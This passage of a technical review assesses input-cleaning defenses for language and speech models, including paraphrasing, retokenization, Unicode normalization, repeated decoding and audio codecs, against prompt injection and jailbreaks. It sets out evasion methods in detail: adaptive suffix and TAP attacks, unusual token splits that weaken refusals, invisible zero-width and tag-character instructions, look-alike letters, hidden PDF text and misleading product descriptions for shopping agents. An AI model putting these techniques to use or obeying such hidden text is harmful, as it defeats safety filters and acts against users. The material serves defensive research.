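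Two of the attacks did worse when the attacker knew about the paraphraser, which seems backwards. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like the missing gradients in image defenses. An attack improves its text by making a change and checking whether the result gets better. The paraphraser may erase a useful change, or make a useless one seem to help because it happened to word the text differently. Beam Search is probably affected most, since the random tokens it adds rarely survive paraphrasing. The search then fails to find a good attack even though good attacks exist.

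An attacker can always go back to the text developed without the defense, so the low success rates of informed attacks do not show that the defense is safe. The higher success rate for each attack is 53.0% for Actor Critic, 17.6% for Beam Search and 95.2% for TAP. Since an attacker needs only one of them, paraphrasing lowered the success rate of the best available attack from 100% to 95.2%.

The defense didn't make the attack computationally demanding either. The informed TAP attack found its best text after 1,080 queries to Gemini, about a five-hundredth of the evaluations in the 2023 suffix search. A language model that proposes sensible wording needs far fewer tries than a search through individual tokens, so the computational barrier that Jain and colleagues hoped might protect language models was absent in this test.

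Paraphrasing had looked much more effective in earlier tests by the same team. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it reduced the success rate of Actor Critic from 97.6% to 1%, Beam Search from 84.4% to 0% and TAP from 82.4% to 40%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the three attacks' success rates fell to between 0% and 36.4%. All of these attacks were non-adaptive. They also targeted email instead of the calendar, so the higher rates on Gemini 2.0 can't be attributed to the newer model alone. But Shi and colleagues report that defenses often performed quite differently on the two generations, and that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Rewording a command provides less protection if the model understands the command in any wording.

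Some defenses that left the planted text alone did far better against the informed TAP attack. A warning at the end of the prompt, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, held the attack's success rate to 10.8%. A separate model that compared Gemini's intended action with the user's request, without reading the invitation, held it to 3.0%. Both defenses suit this scenario but have limits in others. The warning interferes when a user does want to share private data, and the separate model may miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's. Still, a request for a summary gives Gemini no reason to edit the calendar, and a defense can detect that mismatch however the attacker words the instruction.

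### Rewriting documents as plain facts

An assistant can paraphrase documents less faithfully than user prompts, because it needs the commands in a prompt but can often do without those in a document. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in agents, includes a paraphraser instructed to rewrite text as "neutral, factual information only". If that works, a document should come out nearly the same with or without a planted command.

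In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) tested paraphrasing on attacks that imitate the surrounding document. In one example, a financial document describes a fund as medium-high risk, but a planted passage written like an analyst's comment argues that the risk is low. Without a defense, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the fund as low risk. After Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the document in neutral language, Gemini classified the fund as medium-high risk.

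Across 90 trials per model, rewriting lowered the success rate of these attacks from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rewriting worked even better against open commands to ignore earlier instructions, lowering their success rate on Gemini from 38.9% to zero.

These results are encouraging but inconclusive. For Claude, successful attacks fell from 13 to 4, and all the documents were synthetic. Pai used only one paraphrasing model, which ignored every open command even without a defense. Its own resistance to manipulation may therefore explain part of the benefit, as ChatGPT's refusals did in 2023.

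Rewriting text in a neutral tone also doesn't identify false claims. "The fund's risk is low" already sounds neutral and factual. Financial documents were the hardest to protect, and text planted in them still succeeded in 4 of 30 trials on Llama after rewriting. Pai suggests that financial writing naturally contains authoritative recommendations, which survive rewriting more often.

None of the attacks in this test was tuned against the paraphraser, and it is an open question whether someone could write one that reliably survives a neutral rewrite. Results for other defenses suggest caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defenses, not including paraphrasing, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When attackers could revise their text after seeing how each defense responded, the average success of the best attack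 rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

The protection from paraphrasing also depends on which text the system rewrites. Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and an attacker can plant a document that contains instructions and is designed to turn up in the results. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing the question would keep such a document out. Across 11 datasets, paraphrasing typically reduced the document's chance of appearing among the top five results by less than 10%. Attackers recovered the loss by tuning the document on several paraphrases at once, which is the same idea as expectation over transformation, with paraphrases in place of random image changes. Paraphrasing the question also does not change the instructions in the planted document.

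### How well retokenization works

Jain and colleagues retokenized text with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits into "p" and "enguin" but which can also be validly split into "peng" and "uin". The model then receives different token numbers for the same letters.

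Jain and colleagues got the best results on Vicuna and Guanaco by skipping 40% of merges. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over four runs because the splits are random.

| Model | Suffix, normal split | Suffix, 40% skipped | No suffix, normal split | No suffix, 40% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
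| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization stopped a fair number of attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco, but far fewer than paraphrasing did. The results count against the idea behind retokenization, that a suffix needs an exact run of tokens. If each of a suffix's 20 tokens had a 60% chance of staying whole, the entire suffix would survive intact with probability 0.6²⁰, or about once in 27,000 tries. Yet Vicuna still answered 52% of requests with a suffix, compared with 11% without one, so a suffix must often work even after many of its tokens have changed.

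Jain and colleagues also tried an attack string made of single characters, which can't be split further. This applies the idempotence trick from image resizing to text. With retokenization, Vicuna answered 11% of requests that carried this string, the same as with no attack. But without the defense, Vicuna answered only 7% of them, so the attack was weak and its failure doesn't show that retokenization works.

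Better evidence comes from spotlighting, another defense in the Gemini tests. It inserts a special token after every eight characters of untrusted text and tells the model not to trust instructions marked this way. Shi and colleagues found that it works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so it closely resembles retokenization.

With spotlighting on Gemini 2.0, attackers who did not know about the defense succeeded 18.0% of the time with Actor Critic, 13.0% with Beam Search and 75.2% with TAP. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 82.4%, 64.8% and 82.2% of the time. Even Beam Search, which paraphrasing had defeated, found random tokens that worked in broken-up text. Shi and colleagues also expect spotlighting to do poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a whole word.

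### Unusual splits can weaken refusals

Retokenization raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Guanaco's rate barely changed when Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of merges, but it rose as they skipped more, until it was about the same with an adversarial suffix as without one. Falcon's rate fell slightly. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found them coherent. They concluded that models that refuse normally tokenized requests are worse at refusing the same requests when the tokens are broken up.

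Geh and colleagues studied this problem on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They first gave the models ordinary quiz questions split into tokens at random, and measured how far each split was from the normal one. Accuracy fell gradually with distance, so the models still understood questions with fairly unusual splits. When the researchers did the same with a harmful request, the models generally complied least with the normal split and more as the splits grew more unusual.

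An attacker who can choose the split can exploit this without changing a letter of the request. Geh and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more useful answers. On a standard set of requests, chosen splits raised Llama 3's average from 0.023 to 0.275, OLMo 2's from 0.015 to 0.214 and Gemma 2's from 0.020 to 0.150. Llama Guard, a separate safety filter, missed 3.3% of the requests with normal splits and 16.2% with the chosen ones, even though the splits were not chosen to fool it.

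Geh and colleagues suggest that a model can understand a request but fail to refuse it because its two stages of training differ in scale. The model first learns language from an enormous amount of text, enough to understand words even when they are split into tokens in unusual ways. It then learns to refuse from much less data, nearly all of it split normally.

Zheng and colleagues found that models treat unusually split text as if it were misspelled, which fits this explanation. A model without instruction training continues in the same garbled style, while an instruction-trained model answers fluently because it has learned to treat the user's message and its own reply as separate turns. Instruction training teaches a model to give good answers to unusually split text, but its refusals may not carry over equally well.

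### Enforcing normal tokens or training on varied ones

The simplest remedy is to turn any incoming tokens back into text and tokenize the text again. Let κ be the function that turns tokens into text and τ the tokenizer's normal function for splitting text. The transformation is

t(v) = τ(κ(v)),

where v is the sequence of tokens received. Two sequences that spell the same text give the same κ(v) and so the same output. Turning normal tokens back into text recovers that text, so κ(τ(x)) = x for any text x. It follows that

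t(t(v)) = τ(κ(τ(κ(v)))) = τ(κ(v)) = t(v).

Converting every possible token split of a text to one standard split is canonicalization in the strict sense, and the proof for known moves applies in full. If an attacker changes only how the text is split into tokens, the model still receives the same input.

Geh and colleagues object that this solves the problem completely only if each text corresponds to one set of tokens, and real vocabularies contain duplicates. Gemma 2, for instance, has two token numbers for the letter "q" and 8,381 such conflicting pairs in all. But t always returns the tokenizer's normal choice, so duplicates don't let an unusual split through. They do mean that the model can no longer tell which of the two tokens the sender used.

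Operators of hosted models usually have this protection already. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, notes that such services usually accept only text and split it into tokens themselves. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't work there. It remains a danger for open models, whose users control the tokens, and for services that accept tokens directly. An operator who adds random retokenization to a text-only service gives up this protection. The attacker still can't choose the split, but can resend a refused request and get a new random split each time.

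Enforcing the tokenizer's normal split does not undo changes to the text itself. Shi and colleagues randomly dropped vowels and changed capitalization in a planted instruction, keeping the most successful version each round. After 100 rounds, its success rate on Gemini 2.0 had risen from 4% to 32%. Each version had its own normal split, so retokenizing it would have changed nothing. Character-level cleaning or paraphrasing is better suited to removing these changes.

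The other remedy is to train the model on text split into tokens in many different ways. Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout during training so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests too. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on a small Llama model that answered multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary training, the model scored 94% with normal splits and 6.1% with splits chosen to mislead it. After training on uniformly sampled splits, it kept its accuracy on normal splits and scored 69.6% on the misleading ones.

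That is a large gain, but Steger and colleagues measured correct answers, not refusals. Geh and colleagues suspect that a full solution would require building safety into the first stage of training, which only a model's developer can do.

Training a model on varied tokenizations would also make random retokenization less useful as a defense. A model that treats every split alike would respond to an attack suffix the same way after retokenization. Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off for images.

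## What does Unicode normalization remove, and where must it run?

Unicode normalization removes differences between code sequences that represent the same character. It does not remove invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets, so a defender needs separate steps for those. All of this cleaning must happen before a filter checks the text, and the model must read the same text that the filter checked.

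### Equivalent characters and the four forms

A computer stores text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. A font supplies the visible shape, or glyph. People read the glyphs, but a language model's tokens come from the code points, so a person and a model can receive different messages from the same text. One visible symbol can consist of several code points. For example, the emoji of a woman juggling with medium skin tone has five (Di Cristofaro, *Data interference*, 2025).

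The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent codings represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Examples are the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega, and the two codings of an accented letter. Compatibility equivalence is looser and allows differences in appearance or behavior. It covers ligatures (joined letters such as "ﬁ"), the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian text, superscripts, and fractions such as ¼, which is equivalent to 1/4.

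To normalize a text, a program breaks each character into its parts and sorts any accents into a fixed order. The result is called NFD if the program used only canonical equivalences and NFKD if it also used compatibility equivalences. Rejoining the parts where possible turns NFD into NFC and NFKD into NFKC.

Each form is exact within the equivalences it covers, so the proof for known moves applies. Applying different forms in sequence also has the same effect as a single normalization. For example, NFC followed by NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone.

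NFKC and NFKD remove more disguises than NFC and NFD do, but they also remove distinctions that can matter, such as the one between 2⁵ and 25. The Unicode Consortium says these two forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

### Look-alikes and invisible characters

The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a", but it is a different letter and not equivalent in either sense, so all four normalization forms leave it unchanged. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of "paypal" written with Cyrillic letters in place of both a's.

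The same standard includes a table that assigns a prototype to each confusable, or look-alike, character. To compute a text's "skeleton", a program converts the text to NFD, deletes characters that normally have no visible effect, replaces the remaining characters with their prototypes, and applies NFD again. Two texts count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. If a text mixes writing directions, the program first puts its characters in the order a screen would show them.

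The Unicode Consortium's test for confusable text treats visual similarity as transitive, although it isn't naturally so. The Consortium accepts that the test will sometimes match texts that don't look very similar. The test converts each text to a canonical form, called a skeleton, which is meant only for comparison. The skeleton turns the digit 1 into a lowercase l, so a model that received skeletons would get wrong numbers. A filter can safely compare a word's skeleton with those of blocked words, but a developer cleaning text for a model needs a narrower table of substitutions.

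The confusables table also conflicts with NFKC normalization on 31 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The long s of old printing, for example, is a form of s but looks like an f. NFKC turns it into s, while the table turns it into f, so the result depends on which step runs first.

Another approach is to flag words that mix alphabets. This catches the altered "paypal", but not "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Flagging every word that has a look-alike in another alphabet would catch both, but it would also flag many legitimate words.

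None of the four normalization forms deletes zero-width characters or tag characters, and an attacker can use either kind to encode a message that a person won't see on the screen. Zero-width characters control where a line may break or whether neighboring letters join, and some scripts and emoji need them. Tag characters are invisible counterparts to the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks, and are now used mainly in a few flag emoji.

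| Difference in the text | NFC, NFD | NFKC, NFKD | Confusables table | Deleting invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent coded separately | Fixed | Fixed | No | No |
| Ligatures, extra-wide letters | No | Fixed | Some | No |
| Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one | No | No | Fixed | No |
| Zero-width characters | No | No | No | Fixed |
| Tag characters | No | No | No | Fixed |

### How much cleaning helps

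Developers have put such steps in front of classifiers for years. The Adversarial Text Normalizer of 2022 undid character-level attacks on hate-speech and other classifiers without retraining them. Its developers thought retraining was better suited to attacks that changed the wording.

Newer measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, where the attacker wants the detector to mistake AI text for human writing. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) cleaned English text by replacing look-alike characters, simplifying punctuation, removing accents with the help of NFKD, deleting zero-width and similar characters, and collapsing extra spaces. They tried this on the training data, the texts to be classified, both, and neither. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

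| Training data | Detector reads raw text | Detector reads cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

The raw training data included attacked copies of many texts. Three of the attacks changed only letters or spacing, so cleaning turned those copies back into the originals, and deduplication then deleted them. In a sample from the main source of attacked texts, this removed 35.4% of the rows. The cleaned data therefore contained no examples of these attacks. On raw text, the detector trained on cleaned data caught only 11.05% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces.

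The detector trained on raw data caught 85.78% and 73.80% of the same texts. Cleaning the text first raised both figures to 96.98%, the detector's score on unattacked text. Canonicalization should have this effect, since the detector receives the same text with or without the attack. Cleaning made almost no difference against the other attacks, such as paraphrasing, or on two other collections without character tricks.

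Mady and colleagues recommend training on raw text and cleaning only the text the detector reads once it is running. But this beat cleaning both by only two points, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by more than ten. The drop to 79.5% is much stronger evidence that developers who clean the training data also need to clean the running system's input.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, studied what happens when invisible characters do reach a model. Graves asked five models 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction, written in zero-width or tag characters, to give a wrong answer. Graves tested every model with and without a tool for running Python code, which AI agents commonly have. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

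| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With a tool, a model could write a short program to decode characters it would otherwise have ignored. But these averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page, because in three of the four conditions the system prompt mentioned the hidden characters, and in two of those it also explained how to decode them. When the prompt gave no hint, models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and between 0% and 11% of the time with it. An attacker who can only plant a document usually can't supply the hint, although one who writes the description of an agent's tool might be able to.

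The models also differed in which characters they could use. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. A filter that covers only one kind therefore protects some models much better than others. Graves recommends deleting tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before the text reaches the model.

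### Checking too early

Suppose a company blocks messages that contain the word "office". Someone types the word with the single ligature character "ﬃ" in place of the letters "ffi", so the stored word has four characters instead of six.

1. The filter searches for the letters o, f, f, i, c, e and finds no match.
2. The system applies NFKC, which turns the ligature into f, f, i.
3. The model reads "office".

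If c is the filter's check, this system computes c(x) but then runs f(t(x)), so the blocked word appears only after the check. This is the same mistake as checking a file path before resolving it. One of the real cases MITRE lists is a product that searched web addresses for forbidden characters before decoding them, so encoded versions of those characters passed.

Deleting characters after a check causes the same problem. A zero-width space inside "office" hides the word from a simple filter, and removing the space later restores it. MITRE catalogs this error separately as "Validate Before Filter".

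Some filters do the opposite, which can be just as bad. They clean their own copy of a message and pass the original to the model, so the system computes c(t(x)) and f(x). If cleaning deletes tag characters, the filter approves the visible sentence while the model also receives the hidden one. A filter that read the raw text might have detected the hidden sentence.

### Making the filter and the model agree

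The simplest remedy is to clean the text once, when it enters the system, and give the result to both the filter and the model. The system then computes c(t(x)) and f(t(x)), so both programs receive the same characters whichever version the attacker submitted.

Normalization should run after the system has assembled the whole prompt, because joining two normalized texts can produce one that is not normalized. If one field ends in a plain "a" and the next begins with a separate accent, NFC would merge them into one character. All programs that normalize the text should also use the same version of Unicode. An older program may not change new characters that a newer one rewrites, and skeletons can change between versions.

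The order of steps within t matters too. The Cyrillic letter "ё" consists of a Cyrillic "е" and two dots. If a program replaces look-alikes first and then removes accents, it can leave a plain Cyrillic "е" that only a second run would replace. Mady and colleagues use this order and describe their pipeline as idempotent, which is true only if their table also lists such accented letters. The Unicode Consortium's skeleton avoids the problem by separating accents first.

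Attackers can also hide text in encodings that Unicode normalization does not decode. URL encoding writes characters as percent signs and numbers, HTML entities write them as names or numbers, and Base64 writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Attackers can nest these encodings, so one round of decoding may only reveal the next layer.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied AI agents that shop and pay through the Agent Payments Protocol, and built a scanner to find instructions planted in sellers' product descriptions. According to their coverage table, the scanner detected instructions disguised with Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters, HTML entities or full-width letters. It also handled instructions in code blocks, HTML comments and several languages.

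The scanner missed instructions in Base64 and URL encoding, and only partly handled instructions split across several fields. The table shows only whether the scanner detected each disguise, not how often, and has no row for tag characters. Louck and colleagues did not test nested encodings, but they propose handling them by decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it after each pass.

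This is compatible with the purpose of MITRE's advice never to decode the same input twice, which is to prevent a second decoding after the check. If a program finishes all decoding before the final check, a later decoder of the same kind has nothing left to decode. The combined transformation is also idempotent, because it stops only when another round would change nothing.

Repeated decoding needs limits, however. The word "test" is also valid Base64, so a decoder that converted everything it could would turn normal sentences into nonsense. A programmer asking about an encoded web address also needs the model to read the address as typed. A system can handle both cases by scanning the original and every decoded copy, then passing on the original only if all of them are acceptable.

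Even then, the model may do more decoding itself. In Graves' experiment, the Python tool normalized the text after any input filter had run, which is again the wrong order. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until the system has explicitly classified it again. In several settings, the commercial models Schwarz tested that were better at working out disguised requests were also more likely to produce the requested output. For an agent with tools, a filter should therefore check tool output as well as user input.

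Defenders can also compare the raw text with the cleaned text, because a large difference reveals an attempt to hide something, which the cleaned text alone no longer shows. A few zero-width joiners in an emoji are normal, but hiding one 12-character instruction in Graves' tests took 96 zero-width characters in a row.

A filter can also check both versions and block a message if either fails. Louck and colleagues prove that if the strictest result decides, adding a check can never unblock something an earlier check blocked. An added check can cause false alarms, though. Their scanner blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts but 12% of 50 deliberately difficult harmless texts.

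A filter and a model can still split identical text differently if they use different tokenizers. Di Cristofaro gave three language-analysis programs a sentence containing emoji and look-alike characters. A person would count eight words in it, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13. Language-model tokenizers work differently, but the three that Mady and colleagues examined all broke words with look-alikes into unusual fragments. Geh and colleagues found that unusual splits can make a safety filter miss harmful requests.

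Some tokenizers also normalize text. SentencePiece, which is widely used, applies a variant of NFKC by default. If the filter doesn't do the same, the "office" problem can occur inside the model's own software. Using the same tokenizer for both removes this mismatch, but the filter and the model may still interpret the tokens differently.

### Documents with hidden text

A PDF can contain extractable text that does not appear on the page. If a person approves the visible page and a model then reads the extracted text, the person and the model have again read different versions of the document.

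Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, two versions of an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet for each. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but one version of the file also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, that was invisible on the page. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when given that version, and neither added one when given the unaltered file.

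Both assistants noted that the extra problem was missing from the printed page. Codex also wrote that it would treat notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions. Neither assistant complied with a hidden request for a cryptographic signature or visibly answered a hidden request to identify itself. They ignored the hidden text that looked like an attack but accepted the part that looked like more of the user's task. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

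Unicode normalization would not have fixed the sixth problem, because its characters were ordinary. A better defense is to turn the page into an image, read it with text recognition, and compare the result with the extracted text. The comparison will also find harmless differences, since text recognition makes mistakes and some files contain hidden descriptions for blind readers. Working from an image still leaves some risk, because resizing can reveal text that was hidden in the full-size picture.

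### Attacks in ordinary characters

All four normalization forms leave plain English letters, digits and punctuation as they are, so an attack that uses only these characters reaches the model unchanged, even if every step runs in the right order.

Louck and colleagues tested such an attack on shopping agents. A seller's description falsely said, for example, that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The text was undisguised and contained no instructions, so a scanner had nothing to decode and no command to detect. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5.

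The proposed remedy for this attack asks the user to confirm the purchase if they have set no budget and the agent chooses the more expensive of two matching products. It does not examine the text. It flagged all 68 attacks in one test, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product made without a budget.

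## How well do resampling and codecs protect speech and audio models?

Simple audio transformations such as resampling and rounding stop many attacks that weren't designed to survive them, but attackers who plan for them usually succeed. Neural codecs seemed much stronger until 2026, when researchers built attacks tailored to them. The most drastic option is to transcribe speech into text, which discards everything except the words.

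### What each transformation discards

A digital recording stores the height of a sound wave at regular intervals. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, and the bit depth determines how many different heights the file can store. Speech models often use 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz) at 16 bits, which allows 65,536 heights, from −32,768 to 32,767.

A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a rate of 8 kHz keeps only frequencies below 4 kHz. A wave measured fewer than two times per cycle looks like a slower one. At 8,000 measurements a second, for example, a 5 kHz tone can give exactly the same numbers as a 3 kHz tone. A good resampler therefore filters out everything above 4 kHz before it drops any measurements. Raising the rate back to 16 kHz fills in the missing measurements but can't restore the lost frequencies.

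Most frequencies in human speech lie between 300 and 3,000 Hz, according to *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022). Resampling audio to 8 kHz therefore keeps most of the speech and removes an attacker's noise above 4 kHz, but it doesn't remove noise below 4 kHz.

Quantizing from 16 bits to 6 leaves 64 amplitude levels, spaced 1,024 apart on the original scale. Smoothing replaces each measurement with the average or median of its neighbors, which weakens rapid changes. Spectral gating reduces noise by splitting the sound into frequency bands and turning down the parts too quiet to be speech. Ordinary codecs such as MP3, AAC and Opus (common in internet calls and voice notes) save space by discarding what listeners are least likely to notice.

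A neural codec learns what to discard. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, describe the usual design. An encoder network turns the sound into a series of vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A second codebook then approximates the remainder, a third approximates what is still left, and so on:

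r₁ = E(x), qₖ = Qₖ(rₖ), rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

Here E is the encoder and Qₖ picks the nearest entry in codebook k. A decoder network rebuilds the sound from the sum of all the qₖ. For example, suppose the encoder outputs the single number 37 and the first codebook contains multiples of 20. The nearest entry is 40, which leaves −3. If the second codebook contains multiples of 4, the nearest entry to −3 is −4, so the decoder receives 40 − 4 = 36. A codec with few codebooks loses a lot of detail, including some of the speech, while one with many keeps more of both the speech and the attack.

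### Early attacks on speech recognition

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested three simple transformations on speech systems. These appeared to work very well against attackers who didn't know about them. One attack made a classifier of single-word commands misidentify the word 84% of the time. Downsampling cut this to 3.2%, quantization to 2.1% and median smoothing to 2.7%. Quantization lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings only slightly, from 89.2% to 89.0%.

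Whole-sentence transcription was harder to protect. The attack made DeepSpeech, an open speech recognizer, output a sentence chosen by the attacker. The transformations reduced the errors but left many, especially on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

Yang and colleagues then rebuilt the sentence attack for each transformation. For quantization, they added noise only in multiples of the rounding step. If the step is 256, adding 256 to a measurement moves it to the same place in the next interval, so rounding preserves the change. For downsampling, they altered only the measurements that the resampler would keep. For median smoothing, they passed the gradient back to whichever measurement was the median.

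The table gives results for 50 recordings from each of two collections. The last two columns compare the loudest point of the added noise with the loudest point of the speech. Without a defense, the attack needed noise that peaked at about 1.6% of the speech's peak on both collections.

| Transformation | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Noise, LibriSpeech | Noise, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
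| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 92% | 90% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Quantization, step of 256 | 98% | 100% | 28% | 34% |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

All three defenses failed by the usual measure, but they forced the attacker to add more noise. Yang and colleagues call the increase small enough for listeners to ignore. That is hard to accept for quantization, where the noise's peak amplitude was about a third of the speech's. The extra noise would matter to an attacker who has to go unnoticed, but not to one uploading a file that nobody will listen to.

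Yang and colleagues preferred a different defense, which transcribes the first half of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Their own adaptive attacks mostly failed against it, but Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later fooled the check every time by including it in the attack.

### WaveGuard

WaveGuard detects attacks but does not pass on the cleaned recording. It compares the transcripts of a recording x and its transformed copy g(x) by counting the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It divides this count by the length of the longer transcript to get the character error rate, and flags x as an attack unless the rate is below a threshold.

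Besides downsampling, quantization and filtering, Hussain and colleagues tried two transformations that rebuild speech from a compact description of it. The first uses a mel spectrogram, which records how loud each frequency band is over time, with bands spaced roughly as human hearing distinguishes them. The spectrogram leaves out phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle, so the program has to estimate it to rebuild the sound.

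The second, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes each measurement as a weighted sum of the previous ones plus a remainder:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The weights describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and the remainder e(n) represents the sound from the vocal cords. WaveGuard kept 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaced the remainder with random noise. An attacker's change can then survive only if it alters the weights, which carry the sounds of speech.

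The table gives detection accuracy on equal numbers of doctored and ordinary recordings, so guessing would score 50%. The targeted attack makes DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase, and the untargeted one uses a single noise pattern to garble the transcript of any recording. The informed attack is targeted and must make both transcripts match the chosen phrase.

| Transformation | Targeted, unaware | Untargeted, unaware | Targeted, informed |
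|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| Quantization to 6 bits | 98.5% | 88% | 50% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 86% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 95.5% |
| LPC | 100% | 83% | 86% |

The noise that defeated the first three transformations peaked at no more than 2.3% of the speech level, which is quieter than the background noise in a quiet room (about 2.8%). For the other two, the mel spectrogram and LPC, Hussain and colleagues raised the noise limit until detection failed. At 6.7%, WaveGuard was still 84% accurate with the mel spectrogram and 72.5% with LPC. Accuracy fell to 50% only when the noise reached about 18% for the mel spectrogram and 15% for LPC, levels a listener would clearly hear.

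This is the best result for a simple audio transformation against an informed attacker. The backward-pass approximation that treats g as doing nothing didn't work for these two transformations, so the researchers wrote differentiable versions. They also gave the attacker the random noise that LPC would use. But they tested only one attack algorithm on 100 recordings, and a better algorithm might need to add less noise. The attacker also had to fool the recognizer on both the recording and g(x). If a system transcribed only g(x), the attacker would need to fool it only once, so WaveGuard's results don't show how well the mel spectrogram or LPC would work as canonicalization.

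Detecting an attack is also easier than recovering the original words. In one recording from Hussain and colleagues, the speaker says "this is no place for you", but the undefended recognizer transcribed this as "hey google". All five transformations recovered most or all of the sentence. The transformations couldn't do this for an attack designed to survive being played in a room. After quantization, the transcript was still close to the attacker's command and ended in "cancel my medical appointment". WaveGuard could flag this recording because the transcripts before and after quantization differed, but an assistant that acted on the cleaned version might still have canceled the appointment.

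Hossen and Hei found a similar limit in a setting where the attacker has to remove the noise. They added adversarial noise to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that speech recognizers would fail while people could still understand the words. Quantization, downsampling, filtering and compression mostly didn't help bots solve the puzzles, although simple transformations had worked well as defenses in earlier tests. This is probably partly because a defender only has to disrupt one chosen command, while a bot has to recover the right words from noise designed to cause any error.

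An attacker doesn't always need a copy of the recognizer. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked four commercial transcription services using only the text they returned. It took about 300 queries and five minutes to cause some error, and about 1,500 queries and 25 minutes to produce a chosen command. Such an attack accounts for any transformation the service applies, because the returned text is the output of the whole system.

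### Neural codecs in front of speech recognizers

Prescott and colleagues tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, on small versions of two speech recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The attacker didn't know about the codec and could change each sample of the waveform by up to 0.1% of the recording's peak amplitude.

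| Treatment | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

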